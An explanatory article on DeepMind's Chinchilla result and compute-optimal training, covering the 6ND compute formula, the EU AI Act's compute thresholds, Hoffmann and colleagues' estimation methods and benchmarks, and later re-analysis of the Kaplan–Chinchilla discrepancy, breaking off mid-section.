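# The Chinchilla result and the shift from parameter count to training compute in AI governance

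## Parameters, tokens, operations and loss

The Chinchilla result is a finding about how to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed that developers had trained the largest models of the day on too little text for their size. As evidence, they trained a model called Chinchilla, which outperformed models several times larger. Developers could use the result to decide how to spend a computing budget, and for people who write rules about AI, it meant that a model's size was a poorer guide to its abilities than it had seemed.

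A regulator cannot study every model closely, so it needs a number that developers can report easily and that identifies the few models worth a closer look. Such a number is a proxy, a quantity measured in place of capability or risk because those are harder to measure. A regulator could judge which models may be dangerous by their size, the amount of text used in training, the number of arithmetic operations that training took, or their error in predicting text. The European Union's AI Act uses the number of operations, but people still disagree about which quantity is best. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed prediction error as a common yardstick for AI developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Less than two weeks later Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that prediction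 error has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

### Parameters and tokens

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed scheme for combining them, called the architecture. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them. The number of parameters, written N, is the model's size. Most parameters are weights, each of which sets how strongly one unit in the network influences another, so a layer that connects each of 1,000 units to each of 1,000 others has about a million weights.

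*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a shortcut for calculating N in a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. N is about 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which makes 173.9 billion parameters. The embeddings, which are the tables that turn tokens and their positions into such lists, add about 0.6 billion, bringing the total to the 175 billion for which GPT-3 became known.

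Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of the parameter count, N, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. The choice changes N by less than half a percent for GPT-3, but embeddings make up about a third of the 125 million parameters in its smallest version. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that leaving them out can bias estimates made from small models.

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Before training, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which had 50,257 entries in the work of Kaplan and colleagues. Their collection of web pages contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. The letter D stands for the number of tokens processed in training, counting repeated text each time it is used.

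### Loss and perplexity

*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how a language model is trained. The model takes a sequence of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, computes a penalty, and changes the parameters slightly to make the true sequence more likely. A full training run repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens.

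The penalty for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half, and 4.61 for one in a hundred. The loss, technically called cross-entropy, is the average penalty over many tokens, and lower is better.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one eighth has a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, the same as someone guessing among eight equally likely options. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens has a loss of 10.82 and a perplexity of 50,257. Each number determines the other, so both rank models identically, and authors switch between them. For example, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses the term "log-perplexity",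 which is another name for the loss.

A loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing which text and tokeniser were used to measure it. Computer code is more predictable than poetry, so loss on code is lower. A tokeniser that cuts text into longer pieces makes each piece harder to guess, which increases the loss per token even if the model is no worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises this problem with OpenAI's published figures, which span a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. When Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with other developers' models, they divided the total penalty by the number of bytes of text rather than the number of tokens, which corrects for the tokeniser but not for the choice of text.

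Loss also describes a model early in its training. Developers first train a model on a large body of text, which is called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage.

### Where 6ND comes from

Computers do nearly all of this work in floating-point arithmetic, the standard way of handling numbers with a fractional part. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence training computation* (2025) defines one floating-point operation, or FLOP, as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of such numbers. Training compute, written C, is the total number of these operations used to train a model. For a transformer, one can estimate C from N and D alone.

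The first step is the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. Each weight multiplies an incoming value, and the computer adds the product to a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token. (Some software counts a multiply-and-add as a single operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts two, to match the way chip makers state speeds. Anyone who mixes the conventions is off by a factor of two.)

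The computer then runs the backward pass to calculate how to change the parameters. For each layer, it calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed, which determines the adjustment, and how the loss would change if the layer's inputs changed, which it passes back to the previous layer. Across all layers, each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4N operations per token. Adjusting the weights adds almost no arithmetic per token because the computer does it only once per batch, which was about half a million tokens in most of the runs by Kaplan and colleagues.

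Together the two passes cost 2N + 4N = 6N operations per token, and over D tokens:

C ≈ 6ND

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the calculation is 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, using the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters.

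The largest omission from 6ND is part of attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to the tokens before it. Comparing tokens takes arithmetic but no parameters, so the formula misses it. Brown and colleagues ignored attention, saying it typically took less than 10% of the total. By the formula in Kaplan and colleagues, the missing part comes to about 1.4% for GPT-3, which handled at most 2,048 tokens at a time. But it grows with the length of the text. A model of GPT-3's shape trained on passages of 128,000 tokens would need nearly nine tenths as much arithmetic for these comparisons as for its weights, so 6ND would seriously undercount the total.

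The 6ND approximation holds up well for ordinary sequence lengths. Hoffmann and colleagues added up the operations layer by layer for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The gap was wider for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. For Gopher, 6ND gives 5.0 × 10²³ operations, while its developers had reported 5.76 × 10²³ and Hoffmann and colleagues recalculated 6.3 × 10²³. A 25% spread is probably harmless for a rule based on orders of magnitude, except when a model is close to the threshold.

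The formula also covers pretraining only. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put the compute for later fine-tuning at usually around 1% of that for pretraining, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. They wrote before developers began training models at length to reason through problems. In such training, the model first generates its own practice answers. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts the compute for this step separately, while keeping the rule that a backward pass takes twice the compute of a forward one.

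Regulators use the same arithmetic. The European Commission's guidelines treat compute as a combined measure of parameters and training data, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* includes one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The Commission's figure is 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches 6ND.

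### A total, not a speed

FLOP, which measures an amount of work, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a machine's speed. The plural "FLOPs" adds to the confusion because it looks like an abbreviation of the speed, so Heim and Koessler prefer "FLOP" for the total. Their example is Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at that speed, it completes 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. GPT-3's training would take one such chip 32 years.

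In practice, chips run below their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical use at 30% to 50% of that peak in large training runs. At 30%, a thousand A100s would take about 39 days to train GPT-3.

A second way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed per chip and the share of that peak achieved. This helps when a developer keeps N or D secret. The Commission also gives an example of this method, which estimates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP for a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the details, because the share of peak speed is usually a guess.

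Older papers also measure compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit that can be mistaken for a rate because its name includes "per second". It is a total, equal to the work a machine does in one day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

### The cost of running a model

Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. It requires only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N operations per token, or 350 billion for GPT-3, regardless of how many tokens the model was trained on. Adding parameters therefore increases the compute needed both for training and for every later use of the model. Since training takes 6ND operations, inference will have used as much compute as training once the model has processed 3D tokens during inference, which is 900 billion for GPT-3.

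### Two parameter counts

The models described so far are dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain parallel sub-networks called experts, and a small component picks a few of them to process each token. The number of parameters used for any one token, called the active count, is therefore much smaller than the total parameter count.

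The formula should use the active parameter count, because inactive weights perform no multiplications. *ÜberWeb* (2026) does this for Trinity Large, an openly available model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion training tokens. The result is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total count would give 4.1 × 10²⁵, about thirty times too much, and would put the model above the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act. Inference compute also depends on the active count, but running the model normally requires enough memory to hold all 400 billion parameters.

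The practice of counting active parameters separately predates the current popularity of mixture-of-experts models. Brown and colleagues included a column for the share of parameters active on each token in a 2020 table. They entered one half for Google's T5 because it sends each token through only one of its two halves, although it is not a mixture of experts.

### Splitting a fixed budget

With C fixed, more parameters mean fewer tokens. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) derives this trade-off directly from the formula. The 3.15 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3 could have trained a model a tenth of the size on ten times the text, or one ten times larger on a tenth of the text. All three models would have taken the same number of operations to train, but there is no reason to expect them to reach the same loss. The Chinchilla experiment aimed to find the split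 between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss.

A model is compute-optimal if its split between parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss for the training compute used. A model trained on fewer tokens per parameter than that is under-trained, and one trained on more is over-trained. Developers usually over-train deliberately. The extra text still lowers the loss, but by less than using the same operations to train a larger model would have.

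GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, and DeepMind judged it badly under-trained. Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that also appears in *ÜberWeb*, was trained on 4,500 tokens per parameter. It is less than a twentieth of GPT-3's size, but its training took more than five times as many operations.

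## How DeepMind found the best size for a given amount of compute

Between 2020 and 2022, developers with more computing power mostly used it to train larger models on about the same amount of text. Their reason came from Kaplan and colleagues, who had trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and found that the loss follows power laws. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, whatever the model's size, provided there was enough text.

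Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and training tokens. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. (The exponents add up to 1 because N times D is proportional to C.) Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger (10^0.73) on only 1.9 times as many tokens (10^0.27). Hoffmann and colleagues, who later disputed the rule, give the factors as 5.5 and 1.8.

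The rule came from the finding that, in these experiments, larger models reached any given loss after processing fewer tokens. It therefore seemed a better use of compute to train a very large model and stop early than to train a small one until it stopped improving. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" said that its rule for dividing compute between model size and training text would eventually break down. If the amount of text grows as slowly as the rule prescribes, the predicted loss eventually falls below what a model could achieve with so little text. The paper estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3 took 3,640, and the largest dense model of early 2022 took about 9,900 by the 6ND formula. Developers were therefore applying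 the rule in the range where the paper expected it to fail.

### More parameters, the same 300 billion tokens

OpenAI used the rule for GPT-3 within months. Brown and colleagues wrote that, based on this analysis, they trained much larger models on many fewer tokens than was typical. Their 2.7-billion-parameter version was more than seven times the size of RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 Facebook model, but took about the same compute to train.

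On 12 May 2020 the largest language model was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters, according to a later version of *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training methods. The full GPT-3 appeared the same month with ten times as many. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) found that language models had grown by five orders of magnitude between 2018 and 2022, but that very few had 20 to 70 billion parameters. One explanation it favoured, without much confidence, was that after GPT-3 researchers mainly tried bigger models in order to outperform it.

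The Israeli company AI21 Labs made Jurassic-1 slightly larger than GPT-3. The company's *Jurassic-1 Technical Details and Evaluation* (2021) calls for innovations beyond larger networks and more data, then adds, "But size does matter." DeepMind followed with Gopher. Microsoft and Nvidia built the largest of the four, Megatron-Turing NLG (MT-NLG), which *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes as the largest dense language model of its time.

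Hoffmann and colleagues listed these models with their training tokens. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 768 billion | 5.6 | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
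| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MT-NLG (Microsoft, Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

LaMDA is the exception among the older models. The first version of the paper listed its training data as 168 billion tokens, but Hoffmann and colleagues changed the figure to 768 billion when they published the paper at the NeurIPS conference later in 2022.

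Training on 300 billion tokens was partly a habit, but it was also close to the number given by Kaplan and colleagues' formula for a compute-efficient run. The formula gives roughly 280 billion tokens for GPT-3's compute and roughly 370 billion for MT-NLG's, which was nearly three times as large.

This way of improving models was becoming very expensive. *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022) reported that training MT-NLG took three months on more than 2,000 A100 chips. It considered it no longer feasible to get better models just by making them bigger, and proposed switching to mixture-of-experts models instead. DeepMind asked whether a dense model had to be that big.

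### Minimising the loss at a fixed cost

Developers usually know their compute budget in advance, because they know how many chips they have and for how long. They can also usually afford only one training run at full size, so they cannot find the best size by trying several. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the problem as a minimisation. If L(N, D) is the final loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, then the task is:

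minimise L(N, D), subject to FLOP(N, D) = C

The solution is a pair of functions, N_opt(C) and D_opt(C), which give the best model size and number of training tokens for any compute budget C.

For a given amount of compute, the best model size is somewhere in the middle because very small and very large models both waste compute. A very small model can train on an enormous amount of text, but it soon stops improving much. A very large model uses up the compute after a small amount of text, when it is still improving quickly.

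To find the two functions, the team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then estimated the best split in three ways and extended the trends to larger budgets. In each case they assumed that the best parameter and token counts follow power laws, N_opt ∝ C^a and D_opt ∝ C^b, so the main task was to estimate a and b.

### The lower edge of the training curves

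One method plots each model's loss throughout training against the compute used so far. Loss falls as training goes on. Small models have lower loss at first because each token takes them less compute to process, but their curves flatten early. With more compute, larger models reach a lower loss than the small ones.

The team drew these curves for models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which run had the lowest loss, how large the model was and how many tokens it had processed. These points form the lower edge, or envelope, of the curves. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. The slope against compute was 0.50 for both parameters and tokens.

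As training proceeds, developers lower the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Much of the final improvement depends on that decline. In the middle of a long run the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than it would have been at the end of a shorter run planned to stop there. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore trained each model size four times, with schedules that ranged in length by a factor of 16. All the points on their envelope came from the last 15% of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all their models, and Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement between the two papers partly to this.

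### Nine fixed budgets

The most direct method was to fix the compute and vary the model size. The team picked nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For each budget, they trained models of many sizes, each on just enough tokens to use up the budget. At 10²¹ FLOP, a model with 1 billion parameters gets about 167 billion tokens, one with 3 billion gets about 56 billion, and one with 10 billion gets about 17 billion.

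Plotting final loss against model size gives one U-shaped curve per compute budget, which the paper calls an IsoFLOP curve ("iso" means equal). The team fitted a parabola to each curve to find its lowest point, and then fitted a power law through the nine lowest points. The best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the best number of training tokens grew as compute to the power 0.51.

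This method relies on few assumptions, since each valley shows the best model size for its budget without any formula. To check how firm the exponent for parameters was, the team refitted the line to random samples of the data. The exponent mostly stayed between 0.46 and 0.53, well below the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues found. It was similar when the team repeated the experiment on two other collections of text, at 0.50 on C4, a set of web pages, and 0.53 on computer code from GitHub.

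The extrapolation is the weaker part. The largest of the nine budgets was about 190 times smaller than Gopher's, so all the paper's conclusions about models of that size depend on the line staying straight. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that it bends. When they fitted separate lines to the low, middle and high thirds of the points on their training-curve envelope, the slopes differed in a way that suggests the best models for large budgets may be even smaller than the straight line predicts.

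### A formula for the loss

The last method describes every run with a single equation:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Text is not fully predictable, so such a model would sometimes give the actual next token a low probability. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, which limits how closely the model can approach the ideal one. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, which gives the model a limited sample of text and a limited number of updates.

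Hoffmann and colleagues chose the five constants that best matched the final losses of all their runs. Their method gave less weight to runs that fitted badly, so that a few odd results would not distort the outcome. They obtained:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

An E of 1.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 5.4, the lowest that any model could reach on DeepMind's text by this estimate. With these exponents, each doubling of the parameters reduces the size term by 21%, and each doubling of the tokens reduces the data term by 18%, so successive doublings lower the loss by less and less.

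With these constants, one can work out where each of the large models was losing accuracy:

| Model | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Predicted total, including 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.002 |
| Gopher | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| MT-NLG | 0.042 | 0.259 | 1.991 |
| Chinchilla | 0.084 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

These are predictions for models trained on DeepMind's text, not measurements, and the real GPT-3 and MT-NLG were trained on other collections. Still, the table shows how little the extra parameters helped. MT-NLG has three times as many as GPT-3, but its predicted improvement is only 0.011. Its size term was down to 0.04, so even an infinitely large model could have improved on it by only that much. More text could have brought five or six times as much improvement.

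The best split follows from the formula with a little calculus. Since C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), and substituting this leaves a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The lowest point is where the slope is zero, which gives:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side is how much the loss falls for a small percentage increase in parameters, and the right side is the same quantity for tokens. At the optimum, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens therefore lower the loss equally. *Skaling* (2026) uses this condition to find the best split without assuming any particular formula. Gopher was far from meeting it. With the constants above, 1% more tokens would have lowered its loss about four times as much as 1% more parameters.

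Solving for N and D gives:

N_opt = G × (C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^b

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)).

If α and β were equal, a and b would both be one half. In the fit, β is a little smaller, so the data term shrinks more slowly and a growing budget should go somewhat more towards text. Hoffmann and colleagues report a = 0.46 and b = 0.54. The printed exponents give 0.45 and 0.55, presumably because of rounding, but small differences like this grow over a long extrapolation. For Gopher's compute, the printed constants give a best size of 32 billion parameters, while the paper gives 40 billion. Other researchers later found problems with this fit in particular.

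### Where 20 tokens per parameter comes from

The table below sets the exponents beside the advice they imply for a developer with ten times more compute.

| Estimate | Exponent for parameters (a) | Exponent for tokens (b) | Growth in parameters | Growth in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
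| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1 times | 3.2 times |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9 times | 3.5 times |

In all three of DeepMind's estimates, parameters and tokens grow at about the same rate. The paper's main finding is that a developer who doubles model size should also double the number of training tokens.

If both grow at exactly the same rate, their ratio never changes, and one number is enough to describe the best split. The exponents do not determine what that number is. It depends on the constants in front, as *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) shows for a version of the loss formula in which both exponents are one third. Hoffmann and colleagues published tables of the best number of tokens for models of various sizes, and dividing one column by the other gives the tokens per parameter:

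| Model size | Training curves | Fixed budgets | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
| 67 billion | 22 | 25 | 61 |
| 175 billion | 21 | 25 | 69 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |

The popular rule of "20 tokens per parameter" rounds the ratios in the training-curve column, and Chinchilla had exactly that ratio. The fixed-budget results roughly support the rule, but the fitted formula does not, because its best ratio rises steadily with model size. The rule is therefore a good summary of what DeepMind did, but it is less certain to hold in general, particularly for models much larger than those in the experiments.

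With 20 training tokens per parameter (D = 20N), training compute is C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so the best number of parameters, N, is the square root of C/120. For Gopher's reported 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, that gives 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, almost exactly the same as Chinchilla's.

By the same standard, the largest models of the time were far too big for the compute used to train them. According to the training-curve estimates, a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times what OpenAI used. A model with 520 billion parameters, close to the size of MT-NLG, would need 11 trillion tokens and about 60 times Gopher's compute. A trillion parameters would be the best size only with more than 200 times Gopher's compute.

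### Testing the prediction

Hoffmann and colleagues began by testing the older rule from Kaplan and colleagues. For 10²¹ FLOP of training compute, that rule gave a best size of 4.68 billion parameters, while the training-curve estimate gave 2.86 billion. The team trained one model near each size, using the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. The test was small, but almost nothing differed between the two models except size and the amount of training text.

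DeepMind tested its estimates by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher. For that budget, the estimated best size was 67 billion parameters using the training curves, 63 billion using the fixed budgets and 40 billion using the formula. DeepMind chose 70 billion, the upper end of the range, citing the available text and computational efficiency. Chinchilla has 80 layers, like Gopher, but is half as wide, which makes it a quarter of the size.

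The two models took about the same compute to train. With the rounded figures from the paper, 6ND gives Chinchilla about 17% more than Gopher. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists slightly different token counts, 325 billion for Gopher and 1.34 trillion for Chinchilla, which reduce the gap to 3%. Both differences are too small to explain the results.

For Chinchilla, DeepMind also used a newer optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), kept a more precise copy of the weights during training, and slightly changed the tokeniser and mix of texts. In a side experiment with a 680-million-parameter model, Chinchilla's training setup clearly beat Gopher's. Part of Chinchilla's advantage therefore came from these changes rather than from the split between parameters and tokens, and the paper does not measure how much at full scale. The small test at 10²¹ FLOP is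 cleaner evidence in this respect.

### The scores

The paper's headline result is on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from law to astronomy. Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly (67.5% in the abstract), compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. Random guessing would score about 25%, and the benchmark's creators estimated that human experts would score about 90%. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted that the best model in June 2023 would score 63.4%, which Chinchilla exceeded more than a year early.

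On BIG-bench, a collection of unusual tasks contributed by many researchers, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% correct answers over 62 tasks, and Gopher averaged 54.4%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on other tests, including results for the larger MT-NLG where they exist.

| Test | Chinchilla (70 billion) | Gopher (280 billion) | GPT-3 (175 billion) | MT-NLG (530 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
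| LAMBADA (final word of a passage) | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.8 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 80.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 74.9 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 83.7 | 79.3 | 60.5 | 78.2 |
| Natural Questions, 64 examples | 35.5 | 28.2 | 29.9 | – |
| TriviaQA, unfiltered, 64 examples | 72.3 | 61.3 | 71.2 | – |

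Chinchilla beat Gopher by a wide margin on tests of knowledge and reading. On RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from school exams, it was more than 10 points ahead at both levels of difficulty. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, it scored 43.6% to Gopher's 29.5% when neither was given worked examples. On common-sense tests the gap was often only a point or two. Chinchilla's lead over MT-NLG was also narrow on most of the tests they share, but MT-NLG is more than seven times larger and used nearly 50% more training compute.

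### Where Chinchilla did not win

According to the abstract, Chinchilla "uniformly and significantly" outperforms the larger models. The results tables are a little less tidy. Of the 57 MMLU subjects, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51, equally well in two (machine learning and medical genetics) and worse in four:

| MMLU subject | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 32.0 | 37.0 |
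| Econometrics | 38.6 | 43.0 |
| Moral scenarios | 36.5 | 40.2 |
| Formal logic | 33.3 | 35.7 |

Neither model did well on any of these. Their scores are all within 18 points of random guessing, so the gaps may reflect luck as much as ability.

Chinchilla also scored lower than Gopher on four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. It scored 66.2% to Gopher's 83.1% on detecting dark humour, and 47.6% to 63.6% on "crash blossoms", which are ambiguous newspaper headlines. It was 10 points behind on mathematical induction and 3 points behind on logical arguments. The evidence is mixed on whether a larger model has some advantage in mathematics or logic. Several of the tasks on which Chinchilla did worse, across both benchmarks, involve one or the other, but it scored 8 points higher than Gopher on both elementary and high-school mathematics in MMLU.

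On PIQA, Chinchilla tied with Gopher and scored slightly below MT-NLG. Hoffmann and colleagues had figures for both Chinchilla and Jurassic-1 on 16 parts of the Pile, a public collection of texts. Chinchilla also had a higher loss than Jurassic-1 on two of these parts, mathematics problems and chat logs from a technical support channel.

Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile. Hoffmann and colleagues advise caution about this result because Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages. They therefore put more weight on MMLU, BIG-bench and the question-answering tests, where they thought such leaks were less of a concern.

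Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher, but the text it produced was about as toxic. The team generated 25,000 passages from each model without a prompt and had an automatic classifier rate their toxicity. The average score was 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, a difference the team considered negligible.

All this is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget, but much weaker evidence about the exact optimum. Chinchilla and Gopher were DeepMind's only comparable runs at that scale, and two runs are too few to locate the best size. A model with the 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens that the fitted formula recommended might have done better still, but DeepMind did not train one. The experiments also used most of their text only once, so they do not show what happens when a developer runs out of new text and has to repeat it.

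### The cheaper model, and a larger one that beat it

Chinchilla also takes less compute and memory to run than Gopher. It is a quarter of the size, so it needs about a quarter of the memory and about a quarter of the compute per token (140 billion operations, compared with 560 billion for Gopher).

More compute could still make up for a poor split between parameters and training data. Within weeks, Google released PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 768 billion training tokens, or 1.4 tokens per parameter. PaLM used four to five times Chinchilla's compute and outperformed it on a range of tasks. The formula predicts this, with a loss of about 1.92 for PaLM and 1.94 for Chinchilla. *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a summary for DeepMind's website, estimated that the best use of PaLM's training compute would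 have been a model with 140 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of about 1.89 for such a model, which would need roughly a quarter of PaLM's compute per token in use.

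## What later re-analysis kept and corrected

The Chinchilla paper did not settle why two experiments on the same kind of model had produced exponents as far apart as 0.73 and 0.50. Its own results were also inconsistent, because its fitted formula implied far more text per parameter than its other two methods did. In 2024, three groups of researchers explained most of these discrepancies.

### Why the 2020 and 2022 laws disagreed

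Hoffmann and colleagues had offered two explanations for why their 2022 results differed from those Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. The first was that Kaplan and colleagues set the learning-rate schedule for about 130 billion tokens in every run, but also used losses measured much earlier in training. The second was model size. Most of the 2022 models had over 500 million parameters, while many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million, and a curved trend has a different slope among small models than among large ones.

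The evidence for the first explanation was indirect. It showed that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, which does not mean that it changes the best split between parameters and tokens. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with more than 900 training runs, using models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text. They first reproduced the 2020 method and then corrected one thing at a time:

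| Set-up | Exponent for parameters, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for parameters, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 method | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Final layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

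(The first row is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had originally measured 0.88. They arrived at 0.73 by estimating how much compute their runs would have needed with smaller batches.)

The largest correction concerns the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their parameter count along with the embeddings, perhaps because one table served both purposes in their models. Looking up an embedding takes almost no arithmetic, but the final layer does a full multiplication for every token. Leaving it out shrinks the count from 5.2 million parameters to 0.33 million in the smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained, but by only 8% in the largest. As a result, the count grows about 2,500-fold from the smallest model to the largest, when it should grow 174-fold. Estimated compute (6ND)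 grows too fast by the same factor, and inflating the growth of both quantities equally pushes the exponent that links them towards 1.

The second correction concerns warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues warmed up every model for 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At small budgets the best run would have ended before the warm-up did, so small models had to process extra text to finish it. This made the best number of tokens look too high at small budgets, so it seemed to grow too slowly as budgets increased. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warm-up tokens as it had parameters.

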